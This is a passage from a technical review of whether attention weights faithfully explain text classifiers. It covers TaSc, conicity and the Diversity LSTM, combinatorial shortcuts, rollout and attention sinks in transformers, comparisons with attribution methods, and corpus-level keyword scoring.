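Chrysostomou and Aletras left the encoder as it was and gave the classifier a second source of information about each word. Their method, Task-Scaling or TaSc, multiplies each weighted hidden state by a number that depends only on the word itself:

$$h_{\text{scaled}} = \sum_t \alpha_t\, s_t\, h_t$$

In the simplest version, the classifier learns a number $u$ for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's vector by it, and sums the entries of the result to get $s_t$. "Awful" therefore has the same scaling factor in every document. A second version learns a separate number for each entry of the word's vector, and a third passes the scaled vector through a small convolutional network.

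They tested faithfulness by deleting words and counting how often the classifier's decision changed. Each cell below shows the result for the ordinary classifier, then for the simplest version of TaSc, both averaged over five datasets and five encoders. "Product" means attention multiplied by its gradient.

| Test and ranking | Additive attention | Dot-product attention |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of words deleted before the label changes, by attention | 0.44 / 0.39 | 0.60 / 0.52 |
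| Fraction of words deleted before the label changes, by product | 0.32 / 0.17 | 0.41 / 0.21 |
| Label changes after deleting the top word, by attention | 8.4% / 7.3% | 5.4% / 4.3% |
| Label changes after deleting the top word, by product | 11.7% / 14.0% | 8.2% / 11.8% |

Ranking by the product roughly halved the number of deletions needed. On the discharge summaries, which have about 2,200 words, the number fell from 220 to 44. Classification performance stayed about the same in most cases.

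The ordinary heat-map improved much less, and its top word became less likely to change the label. This is unsurprising because the output score is now $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t c_t$, so a heat-map of $\alpha_t$ leaves out one more factor than before. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ includes that factor, as does the product of the gradient and $\alpha_t$. TaSc therefore helps people who compute a gradient much more than those who look only at the attention weights.

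The benefit for plain attention also depended on the encoder. With a GRU, the fraction of deleted words fell from 0.57 to 0.45, but with the MLP and convolutional encoders it rose slightly. This is consistent with TaSc mainly offsetting the effects of mixing.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with attention, because TaSc may have made the classifiers' decisions easier to overturn in general. In most cases, classifiers with TaSc also needed fewer deletions when Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked the words by leave-one-out, gradients or Integrated Gradients. They also report that the product with TaSc beat these three methods in 40 of 50 comparisons, but they applied the three methods to classifiers without TaSc, so part of that advantage may come from the change of classifier.

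### Hidden states that are nearly alike

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) proposes another reason why different attention weights can give the same prediction. If all hidden states are nearly the same, all their weighted averages are nearly the same too. In the erasure formula, every contribution $c_i$ is then close to the score $z$, so erasing one item changes little.

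They measured this similarity with *conicity*, which is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all hidden states:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Conicity is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction. For ordinary LSTMs it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors in random directions. Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that the hidden states summarise the whole text, and that this is also why attention often falls on punctuation. In Amazon reviews, punctuation made up 10.5% of the tokens but received 34.0% of the attention.

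Attention can still matter when conicity is high, because hidden states may share a large component that the output layer ignores while their contributions to the output differ widely. The diabetes classifier had a conicity of 0.61, compared with 0.46 for anemia, yet F1 fell to 0 when Tutek and Šnajder permuted the attention weights of diabetes classifiers or made them uniform.

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of making hidden states more diverse. The Orthogonal LSTM removes from each new hidden state the component in the direction of the sum of the earlier ones. The Diversity LSTM keeps the usual architecture but adds conicity, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. The table compares an ordinary LSTM with the Diversity LSTM.

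| Dataset | Conicity | Accuracy | Attention on the rationale | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 / 0.20 | 81.8 / 80.0 | 0.35 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.83 |
| IMDb | 0.69 / 0.08 | 89.5 / 88.5 | 0.47 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.89 |
| Yelp | 0.53 / 0.06 | 95.6 / 95.4 | 0.44 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.79 |
| Amazon | 0.50 / 0.05 | 93.7 / 92.9 | 0.35 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.77 |
| Anemia | 0.46 / 0.09 | 88.5 / 90.1 | 0.61 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.72 |
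| Diabetes | 0.61 / 0.08 | 92.3 / 92.0 | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.65 / 0.76 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 / 0.15 | 93.5 / 91.0 | 0.63 / 0.88 | 0.72 / 0.96 |
| Tweets | 0.77 / 0.24 | 87.0 / 87.0 | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.65 / 0.80 |

For each classifier, a separate model learns to choose the rationale, a short selection of words from which the classifier can still predict the label accurately. On average, the Diversity LSTM put 54% more of its attention on these words than the ordinary LSTM did. This comparison is more relevant to the heat-map than permuting the weights is, because it concerns words rather than hidden states.

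The gain is less convincing on Amazon reviews than on tweets. On Amazon reviews, the attention on the rationale rose from 0.35 to 0.40, but the rationale grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so each selected word received less attention on average. On tweets the rationale also grew, but the attention on it rose much more.

The last column uses Pearson's correlation. For film reviews, this was already 0.80 with an ordinary LSTM, whereas Jain and Wallace found a Kendall's tau of only 0.37 with their BiLSTM. The models and gradient scores differ somewhat, but much of the gap probably comes from the change of measure. Mohankumar and colleagues report an average increase of 65% over all their tasks. Tasks with very low starting values raise that average a lot. In one question-answering task, for example, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.70. For judging whether one sentence follows from another,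 the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

They also erased hidden states in order of attention. In several datasets, both new models changed their label after far fewer erasures than the ordinary LSTM. Permuting the attention weights also changed the new models' outputs more, partly as a direct result of making the hidden states differ from one another.

Even when hidden states are diverse, each one may not represent the word at its own position. Swapping the hidden states of two positions leaves conicity unchanged, so the training objective doesn't penalise a model for storing the evidence from "awful" at the position of "was". The results for rationales suggest that this doesn't usually happen, but the method doesn't rule it out.

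The Diversity LSTM lost little accuracy, while the Orthogonal LSTM lost about 5 points on the diabetes dataset. A classifier with attention and no recurrent encoder reached 80.1 on SST and 88.3 on IMDb, about the same as the Diversity LSTM. On such data, the simpler encoder avoids the mixing. The Diversity LSTM has a clearer advantage on Yelp, tweets and question answering, where context matters more.

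Fifteen computer science graduates also compared heat-maps from the two models, with three judging each example, and preferred the Diversity LSTM's for 72% of Yelp reviews. Their preference is evidence only that the heat-maps are plausible. They probably looked more sensible because the share of attention on punctuation in these reviews had fallen from 28.6% to 3.1%.

### When the pattern of weights carries the label

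The remaining cause is that attention weights can themselves carry information, as Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* This would be true even if every hidden state represented one word. A classifier could attend to the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, whatever those words are, and its later layers could then recover the label from the position of the attention. The paper calls this a *combinatorial shortcut*.

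To show that such shortcuts can develop, they added four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDb film review. The classifier computed its query from the whole review but could attend only to these four letters and the first five tokens. If attention only picked out informative words, it would give the letters little or no weight.

With a layer that sums the weighted word vectors, 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews went to "A". In negative reviews, 93.5% went to the letters, almost all of it to "B", "C" and "D". Bai and colleagues suggest that slight differences in the letters' word vectors caused this split, since the vector for "A" is a little closer to "good" than to "bad" and the others are a little closer to "bad". The classifier apparently got the review's sentiment through the query and encoded it in which letters received attention.

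The classifier labels such a review positive because of the words that influenced the query, but a heat-map of the review would be dark at "A". The map would correctly show which vector entered the next layer, and erasing "A" might well change the label.

The experiment strongly encouraged this shortcut by preventing the classifier from attending to most of the review. It shows that shortcuts are possible, but not how common they are in ordinary classifiers. Jain and Wallace's classifiers use the same query for every text, but their attention weights can still depend on the whole document because the hidden states do.

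Bai and colleagues tried two remedies. In random-attention pretraining, they first train the rest of the network with random attention weights, so that the weights carry no information about the label. They then freeze these layers and train only the attention component. In instance weighting, they multiply each training example's loss by

$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid m)}$$

where $y$ is the label and $m$ is the pattern of attention weights. An example counts for less if its attention pattern gives away its label. The table shows the percentage of attention on the four letters, with either the summing layer or a recurrent convolutional network (RCNN) after the attention layer.

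| Later layer and label | Ordinary | Random-attention pretraining | Instance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summing, positive | 68.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Summing, negative | 93.5 | 20.6 | 6.7 |
| RCNN, positive | 17.0 | 2.6 | 20.5 |
| RCNN, negative | 85.2 | 15.7 | 20.8 |

Both remedies greatly reduced the attention on the letters in most cases. The exception was positive reviews with the RCNN, where instance weighting raised it from 17.0% to 20.5%. Instance weighting still worked as intended there, because the letters now receive almost equal attention in positive and negative reviews, so their total attention no longer reveals the label.

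They also tested the remedies in L2X, a method that uses attention to select a few words to explain another classifier. They gave L2X the classifier's prediction as well as the text, and measured how often the classifier gave the same label from the selected words alone. For film reviews, agreement rose from 48.8% to 97.1% with pretraining and 94.3% with instance weighting. On Yelp, it rose from 77.8% to 99.0% and 87.7%. But the ordinary version of L2X, which isn't given the prediction, reached 89.2% on film reviews and 88.2% on Yelp, so instance weighting did not improve on it for Yelp. High agreement shows that the selected words are enough to produce the label, but not that the classifier relied on them.

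### Training for other goals

Some more recent work trains attention to agree with people. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports on three additions to the training objective of recurrent classifiers: one rewards attention for concentrating on fewer words, one guides it with a heuristic, and one uses words marked by human annotators. All three made the heat-maps more plausible to some degree, and the encoder was again crucial whichever addition produced the gain. This doesn't show that the highlighted words drive the predictions, and training a classifier to highlight the words people expect could make the real basis for its predictions harder to detect.

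Other methods don't rely on attention weights at all. *DeepFaith* (2025) presents a general method for producing faithful explanations of any model without changing the classifier. Its explanations scored higher than those of all the other methods tested on LSTM and transformer classifiers for IMDb, and about as high as the best of them on AG News.

Researchers have also begun to train language models to explain their own classifications in words. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used erasure to find the most influential word in each text and built example explanations around it. It covered two Llama-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on three classification tasks. This method trains the model directly on the result of an importance test, which most of the attention repairs do only indirectly. But the explanations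 can be only as good as that test, and erasure can underrate words that duplicate each other's evidence.

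## Does the answer change for transformer classifiers?

The classifiers in the 2019 experiments mostly had a recurrent encoder, which carried information between words, and one attention layer on top. In a transformer, attention is the only way for one position to receive information from another, so the model clearly needs it. That was in doubt for some of the simpler classifiers. But a transformer's attention weights are spread over many layers and heads, so anyone who wants to highlight words by attention has to reduce those weights to one shade per word.

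BERT is a transformer pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text. People then fine-tune it, or train it further, to classify documents. The base version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it produces 1.44 million attention weights for a text of 100 tokens.

### From a million weights to one heat-map

Every position in a transformer has its own set of attention weights, so the first decision is which position's weights to show. BERT adds a classification token at the start of the text, and the output layer predicts the label from that token's final hidden state. Most heat-maps therefore show the attention weights from the classification token to each word. A language model that generates its label as the next word has no such token, so the natural choice is the position from which it predicts that word.

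The heads also have to be combined, usually by averaging. This treats them as equally important and similar in function, which they may not be. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, cite Clark and colleagues (2019), who found that some heads in BERT attend to words at a fixed distance, and others to words in a particular grammatical relation. Each layer also joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by a learned matrix, which can amplify one head's output and shrink another's almost to zero.

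Suppose one head gives "awful" a weight of 0.9 and "was" a weight of 0.1, while a second head gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The averages are 0.475 for "awful" and 0.525 for "was", so "was" is darker in the heat-map. If the learned matrix zeroes out the second head's output, the layer passes on mostly information from the position of "awful".

The last decision is which layer to use. *Learning to Explain* (2026) describes averaging the attention weights of the last layer as the simplest approach. That layer is closest to the label, but eleven earlier layers have already mixed the hidden states it averages, so the state at "awful" may contain much information from other words. First-layer weights apply to vectors that each still represent a single word, but eleven more layers follow before the label. Chrysostomou and Aletras avoided the choice by adding one new attention layer on top of BERT, though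 that layer also averages states that BERT has already mixed.

### Combining the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed *attention rollout*, which combines the attention weights from all layers. Han, Lee and Lee (2025) explain in *Contrast-CAT* that rollout also accounts for skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of its attention. Each position therefore keeps some of the information it had before the layer.

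Rollout averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $A$, in which row $t$ holds the attention that position $t$ pays to every position. It adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connection, halves the sum so that each row still adds up to 1, and multiplies the results for all layers. With two layers,

$$R = \tilde A^{(2)} \tilde A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde A = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + I)$$

Take a two-layer classifier that reads "was awful" and gets its label from the first position. Let its attention matrices be

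$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row of $A^{(2)}$ is the last-layer heat-map, with 0.6 for "was" and 0.4 for "awful". Adding the identity and halving changes that row to (0.8, 0.2) and the rows of the first layer to (0.55, 0.45) and (0.05, 0.95). Rollout gives "was" a weight of 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.45 and "awful" 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.55.

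| Heat-map | was | awful |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Rollout | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Product without the identity matrix | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The order reverses because the first layer mixed much of "awful" into the first position, and the last-layer heat-map counts all of that as "was".

Rollout addresses the problem of evidence at the wrong word by using the attention weights of earlier layers to estimate how much of each word has reached each position. The estimate is crude, partly because halving the sum assumes that attention and the skip connection contribute equally. The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Rollout also leaves out the sizes of the vectors being averaged and everything the network does between attention layers.

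Neither last-layer attention nor rollout takes the label into account. Han and colleagues ranked the words of each text once for one class and once for another, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau was 1.00 for both methods on all four datasets, as expected, since neither formula includes a class. So rollout, despite using many layers, still doesn't show whether a word counts for or against a class.

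### Separators, punctuation and first tokens

Softmax makes the weights of every head add up to 1, so a head must distribute its attention over the tokens even when no word in the text is useful to it. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the deeper layers of BERT consistently give much of their attention to the classification token and the separator, a special token that marks the boundary between segments, whether or not these are relevant. Researchers call such a position an *attention sink*. One explanation is that a sink lets a head have almost no effect. If the vector a head gets from the separator is close to zero, attending to it adds almost nothing, and the skip connection carries the hidden state forward nearly unchanged.

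Where the sinks form depends on the model. *JTCSE* (2025), a paper on sentence representations, reports that the deeper layers of BERT-like models focus on the separator or on punctuation at the end of the sentence. In language models that read from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that this limits how much the later tokens mix, and that the token's position matters more than its identity. But a model trained with a special start token at the beginning of every text comes to rely on that token, and the sink disappears if the token is removed when the model is run. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) finds that sinks in the translation model NLLB-200 depend on the token itself. They form at the tag that names the language and at punctuation marks, which attract attention in proportion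 to their frequency in the training corpus.

A token's position can have a large effect on how much attention it receives. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured attention at different distances in a Llama model with about one billion parameters. On average, a token 95 positions back received only 13% as much attention as a token 5 positions back. At 100 positions back, where their sampling happened to hit the start of the text, attention was 3.7 times as high as at 5 positions back.

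For a heat-map, a sink means that someone has to decide what to leave out. Suppose that the last layer gives the following weights to a short review:

| Position | All positions | Without the separator | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| awful | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| full stop | 0.20 | 0.67 | – |
| separator | 0.70 | – | – |

The first version shows almost nothing about the words, and the second is darkest at the full stop. The third looks like a sensible explanation, but it doesn't show that the two words together received a tenth of the attention.

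*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* recommends keeping only content tokens for any analysis that uses attention weights. That works if the sink contributes nothing. But the hidden state at a full stop may contain information from the whole sentence, and filtering out the full stop would then hide one way that information reaches the classifier's output. Rollout has a different weakness, because it counts attention to a sink as a flow of information even when the vector there is close to zero.

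### The case for using attribution methods instead

Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should try to repair attention for this purpose. They observe that most work on attention as explanation aims to find which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that the implied user is a model developer. Developers need faithful explanations more than plausible ones, because they want to know what the model does, including where it departs from human intuition. Attribution methods were designed to find the most important input words, and they typically account for the whole path from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point on that path.

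A gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass, which weakens the two practical defences of attention they consider, that it is easy to extract and takes little compute. They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by how well it matches gradient-based scores, since anyone who trusts those scores enough to judge attention by them could use them as the explanation instead.

The argument about the path is even stronger for a transformer than for a classifier with one attention layer, because the weights of any one layer don't reflect what the other layers compute.

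The best reply is that the alternatives have problems too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness. The scores must predict, within some tolerance, how the model's output changes when the input is altered, and training must have prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. The paper argues that gradients fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes to a word's vector, while people want to know about larger changes, such as removing the word. It argues that methods that remove or mask words fail the second because the altered texts are unlike the training data. Neely and colleagues found that attribution methods barely agree with one another on DistilBERT, so a developer has little reason to trust whichever one is at hand.

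Bastings and Filippova had already conceded much of this. They acknowledge that erasure tests can be distorted because the altered texts are unfamiliar to the model, that some attribution methods have proved unreliable, and that a list of word scores can never fully explain a deep network. They also accept that attention may be useful for other goals or users. They cite an experiment by Strout and colleagues (2019) in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster.

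Eggen and colleagues defend attention by arguing that an explanation should preferably use mechanisms known to be central to the model, as attention is in a transformer. That is a reason to include attention in an explanation, but it doesn't justify showing the weights alone, and they accept that the weights do not directly determine the output. The reply as a whole weakens the assumption that any attribution method will do better than attention, but experiments are needed to find out which methods do.

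### Adding gradients and relevance to attention

Several methods keep the attention weights but combine them with information about the label. Grad-SAM, which Barkan and colleagues introduced in 2021, multiplies each weight by the gradient of the label's score with respect to that weight. In the notation of Eggen and colleagues,

$$M = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{\ell h} \circ \mathrm{ReLU}(G^{\ell h})$$

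where $A^{\ell h}$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $G^{\ell h}$ holds their gradients, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the method keeps only attention that raises the score. Without the ReLU, the sum of the products for one head would approximate how much that head's attention weights contribute to the score, assuming that the score responds roughly linearly to them.

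Eggen and colleagues use $M$ to compute Shapley values. In the first of their three versions, the value of a set of words is the sum of the words' entries in the classification token's row of $M$. Each word's Shapley value therefore equals its own entry, so the calculation adds no information to the attention-gradient product.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* distributes the output score backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the words. For example, if two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a score of 4, a simple rule would pass 3 back to the first and 1 to the second. Each kind of layer needs its own rule. TransAtt, a method by Chefer and colleagues (2021), propagates relevance through all layers of a transformer, combines it with the gradients of the attention weights, and joins the layers by rollout.

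Other methods start from the hidden states. CAT, by Qiang and colleagues (2022), multiplies the hidden state at each position by its gradient. AttCAT also weights the result by the average attention that the position receives. Contrast-CAT, Han and colleagues' own method, first subtracts the hidden states of a reference text that the classifier does not assign to the label, to remove features unrelated to that label.

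### Tests on fine-tuned classifiers

Han and colleagues compared these methods on BERT classifiers for four sentiment datasets, using 2,000 test texts from each except SST-2, whose smaller test set they used in full. They removed the 10% of tokens that a method ranked highest, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and recorded how far the probability of the class fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve. A higher value means the top-ranked tokens mattered more.

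| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
| Rollout | 0.327 | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.339 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.312 | 0.235 | 0.356 | 0.266 |
| Relevance propagation, all layers | 0.242 | 0.190 | 0.310 | 0.233 |
| TransAtt | 0.461 | 0.473 | 0.432 | 0.458 |
| CAT | 0.482 | 0.440 | 0.452 | 0.632 |
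| AttCAT | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |

Last-layer attention did better than several more elaborate methods. Rollout, which combines attention across layers, was clearly worse on three datasets and not meaningfully better on IMDb, so combining layers does not reliably help. But CAT, which uses no attention weights, beat last-layer attention on all the datasets, and by a wide margin on IMDb.

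AttCAT adds attention weights to CAT, so the difference between their scores measures how much attention contributes. Adding the weights raised the score by 0.045 on Amazon and by 0.009 on SST-2. Since most of AttCAT's success comes from the hidden states and their gradients, its good results don't show that a heat-map of attention weights alone is a good explanation.

The very low scores for attention times gradient need a different explanation. When Han and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked tokens first, this method scored between 0.660 and 0.709, about as high as Contrast-CAT scored when they removed its highest-ranked tokens first. The method evidently identified the decisive tokens but ranked them lowest. A reversed sign somewhere in the computation would produce this pattern and explain the conflict with Liu and colleagues, who found that attention times gradient had the fewest violations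 of any score based on attention. If the sign was reversed, the figures for Grad-SAM are probably too low as well.

Contrast-CAT's lead is also less impressive than it looks, because the method selects its rankings with almost the same test that later scores them. It produces many candidate rankings for a text, removes each ranking's top tokens one at a time, and discards the rankings for which the probability falls too little.

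Firmawan and Darnoto's *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (July 2026) covers more models but is weaker. They fine-tuned BERT and three related transformers on film reviews and on 24,783 tweets, 5.8% of them labelled as hate speech. They took last-layer attention from the classification token, averaged it over the heads, and compared it with SHAP. For 200 test texts from each dataset, they replaced each method's top-ranked tokens with a mask token and measured the average change in the classifier's confidence, in percentage points. Each cell gives the change for attention, then for SHAP.

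| Model | IMDb, 1 token | IMDb, 5 tokens | Tweets, 1 token | Tweets, 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.3 / 18.4 | 28.4 / 42.7 | 8.7 / 14.2 | 21.3 / 33.8 |
| RoBERTa | 13.2 / 21.3 | 31.7 / 47.1 | 9.4 / 16.8 | 23.5 / 37.4 |
| DistilBERT | 10.8 / 16.9 | 26.1 / 38.5 | 7.9 / 12.6 | 19.7 / 30.2 |
| DeBERTa | 14.1 / 22.8 | 33.2 / 49.3 | 10.2 / 18.1 | 25.1 / 39.8 |

SHAP's tokens changed the model's confidence about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as attention's in every comparison. The test favours SHAP somewhat, because SHAP also calculates its scores by masking tokens. Firmawan and Darnoto trained each model from one random seed and don't report margins of error. They also don't report results for random tokens, so the table doesn't show how much better than chance attention did.

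The results for the tweets have a more serious problem. The best classifier was 91.3% accurate, but a program that always answered "not hate speech" would be right 94.2% of the time. The reported precision of 90.2% and recall of 89.4% are also inconsistent with that accuracy. If they refer to the hate-speech class, the accuracy should be close to 99%, and the usual ways of averaging over both classes don't reproduce the reported figures. The film-review results don't have this problem and point in the same direction as those of Han and colleagues, but they add little independent evidence.

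### Language models used as classifiers

Many people now classify texts by describing the task to a general language model, without fine-tuning it. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested this use with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on IMDb, SST-2 and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

Huang and Chan first found a flaw in an existing test, which blanks out each token at random with a probability that depends on its importance score. Methods that give high scores to many tokens keep more of the text, and this alone can improve their results. On IMDb with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while last-layer attention kept only 17, and the random scores did much better on the test. Huang and Chan therefore rescaled each method's scores so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens,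 and repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95%.

They report two results for each method. *Sufficiency* is high if the output stays the same when the model keeps mainly the high-scoring tokens. *Comprehensiveness* is high if the output changes when those tokens are removed.

On sufficiency, last-layer attention slightly outperformed all four gradient-based methods on both sentiment datasets with both models. On IMDb, it scored 0.603 with one model and 0.495 with the other, compared with 0.585 and 0.484 for the best gradient-based method. On SST-2, the margins were 0.004 and 0.002. This is the strongest recent evidence against generally preferring attribution methods to attention, at least when those methods are gradient-based.

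On comprehensiveness, by contrast, attention did worse than most of the gradient-based methods on SST-2 with both models, and random scores beat attention and all four of those methods. On BoolQ with one of the models, attention scored 1.574, compared with 1.888 for random scores and more than 2.1 for the gradient-based methods. When random scores do this well, either the explanations are poor or the test is not measuring what it should. Huang and Chan note that most methods beat random scores only when the test keeps or removes more than half of the tokens, and that they cannot tell whether this is because the model needs context or because the top tokens are in the wrong order.

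For someone who prompts a language model to classify reviews, these results give no good reason to prefer a plain gradient over last-layer attention, and little reason to rely on either.

### Changing attention inside a language model

Dangal and Shakya changed the attention itself instead of deleting tokens, using GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two Llama models of about 1 and 3 billion parameters. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, in every head and layer, and checked whether the models made better use of earlier text. If these tokens helped because of the attention they receive, increasing that attention should have improved the models' use of earlier text.

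The largest constant raised average attention to these tokens by 16 to 24%, but this brought little or no benefit. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. The larger Llama got worse, though that result comes from only two random seeds.

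Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model is doing but does not control how well it uses context. They think such tokens matter because of the information in their hidden states. This agrees with the algebra of the simple classifier, where a position's effect depends on both its weight and its contribution.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. In OPT-1.3B, average attention to these tokens rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and such a small change might have little effect even if attention matters a great deal. They verified the increase only at a distance of 5 tokens, although many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. They also argue that how quickly attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts. But in their data, attention fell more slowly in OPT-1.3B than in the smaller Llama, and OPT-1.3B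 retrieved more facts at long distances (84.0% against 58.5% at 80 tokens), as one would expect if attention mattered.

The study bears on classification only indirectly. All four models predicted words, and none had been fine-tuned to label documents. Dangal and Shakya also pushed attention towards a whole category of tokens, averaged over all heads and layers, whereas a heat-map highlights particular words in one text. To test whether those words affect a transformer classifier's label, someone would have to change the attention on the darkest ones and see whether the label changes, much as Serrano and Smith did for classifiers with a single layer.

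## How can attention be pooled over a corpus to find each label's keywords?

Shi and colleagues add up attention weights over a whole training corpus to find the words a classifier attends to most when it predicts each label.

They object to single heat-maps because contradictory examples are easy to find, especially if the text is noisy or comes from a different domain than the training data. They also object that a model may attend to punctuation or stop-words (very common words such as "the"), as Mohankumar and colleagues had seen in Amazon reviews.

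A heat-map also does not group related words. If a classifier assigns a story to Sports and attends to "player", "coach", "basketball", "golf", "nba" and "nhl", the reader sees six dark words. Shi and colleagues want the explanation to sort them into roles, games and leagues. Finally, a person has to judge whether the dark words were important to the prediction.

Shi and colleagues pool the attention weights to deal with contradictory examples, and add a second attention layer to group the words. They test whether a simpler classifier can predict the labels from the keywords, instead of using a human judge.

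### The keyword score

The method works with any encoder, as long as the classifier computes one attention weight for each word. Shi and colleagues run the trained classifier on every document in the training corpus and record the predicted label and the attention weights. For each word $w$ and label $l$, they add up the attention on $w$ in all documents with the predicted label $l$. They then divide this sum by the number of times $w$ occurs in the whole training corpus, plus a constant:

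$$s(w,l) = \frac{\sum_{d \in C_l}\ \sum_{t:\, w_t = w} \alpha_t^{d}}{n(w) + \gamma}$$

Here $C_l$ is the set of training documents that the classifier assigns to $l$, and $n(w)$ is the count of $w$ across all training documents. The constant $\gamma$ was 1,000 in the test of the keywords.

Suppose a classifier labels 20,000 training reviews as negative. The weights in each review add up to 1, so these reviews contain a total of 20,000 units of attention. The table gives hypothetical figures for three words.

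| Word | Attention in negative reviews | Count in the corpus | Attention divided by count | Score with $\gamma$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 600 | 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| the | 5,000 | 500,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| awfull | 2.4 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.0024 |

"The" gets a quarter of all the attention, but it is so common that its score is only 0.01. The misspelling "awfull" occurs three times, with an average weight of 0.8. Without the constant, it would rank first even though it appears in at most three reviews. The constant hardly changes the score of "the" and lowers the score of "awful" by a third, but it divides the score of "awfull" by more than 300.

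The score is a product of three factors:

$$s(w,l) = \frac{n(w)}{n(w)+\gamma} \times \frac{n_l(w)}{n(w)} \times \bar\alpha_l(w)$$

where $n_l(w)$ is the number of times the word occurs in documents with the predicted label $l$, and $\bar\alpha_l(w)$ is its average attention weight there. If 1,800 of the 2,000 uses of "awful" are in negative reviews, its average weight in them is 600/1,800, or 0.33, and its score is 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.2. To score highly, a word has to be fairly common, occur mostly under one label, and attract a lot of attention there.

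The constant gives rare words little chance of becoming keywords. A word that occurs 50 times can't score above 50/1,050, or 0.048, even if it gets all the attention every time. This is sensible in a summary of a corpus, but a word missing from the list can still decide the label of the few documents that contain it.

The middle factor is a weak filter for words that don't distinguish between labels. Suppose a word occurs 3,000 times with an average weight of 0.1. If all its uses are in negative reviews, its negative score is 300/4,000, or 0.075. If half of them are in positive reviews, it scores 0.0375 for both labels. The score only halves, even though the word now occurs equally often under both labels and attracts the same attention. The filter is stronger with five labels, because an evenly spread word's score would fall to a fifth.

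Document length also affects a word's score. The average attention weight is 0.2 in a five-word review and 0.002 in a 500-word review. Other things being equal, a word that appears mainly in short reviews will therefore score higher than one that appears mainly in long reviews.

Shi and colleagues write the score as a probability, $p(w \mid y = l)$, but the scores for a label don't add up to 1 over the vocabulary. Dividing each attention sum by the number of documents in $C_l$ would give a probability distribution, but it would also bring stop-words back to the top. In the example, "the" would have a probability of 0.25 and "awful" 0.03. Dividing by word counts instead removes stop-words, but the resulting scores aren't probabilities, so it is safer to treat them as a ranking.

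Comparing scores between labels also requires care, because a label with more documents has more attention to add up. Shi and colleagues assume that all labels are equally common. They built two of their three datasets with equal numbers of documents per label, but anyone applying the method to hospital records, where most patients may not have the disease, would need to correct for the unequal numbers.

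### Why the labels are the classifier's own

The set $C_l$ contains the documents that the classifier assigns to label $l$, whether or not the assignment is correct. Shi and colleagues say in a footnote that they define it this way because their goal is to explain the model.

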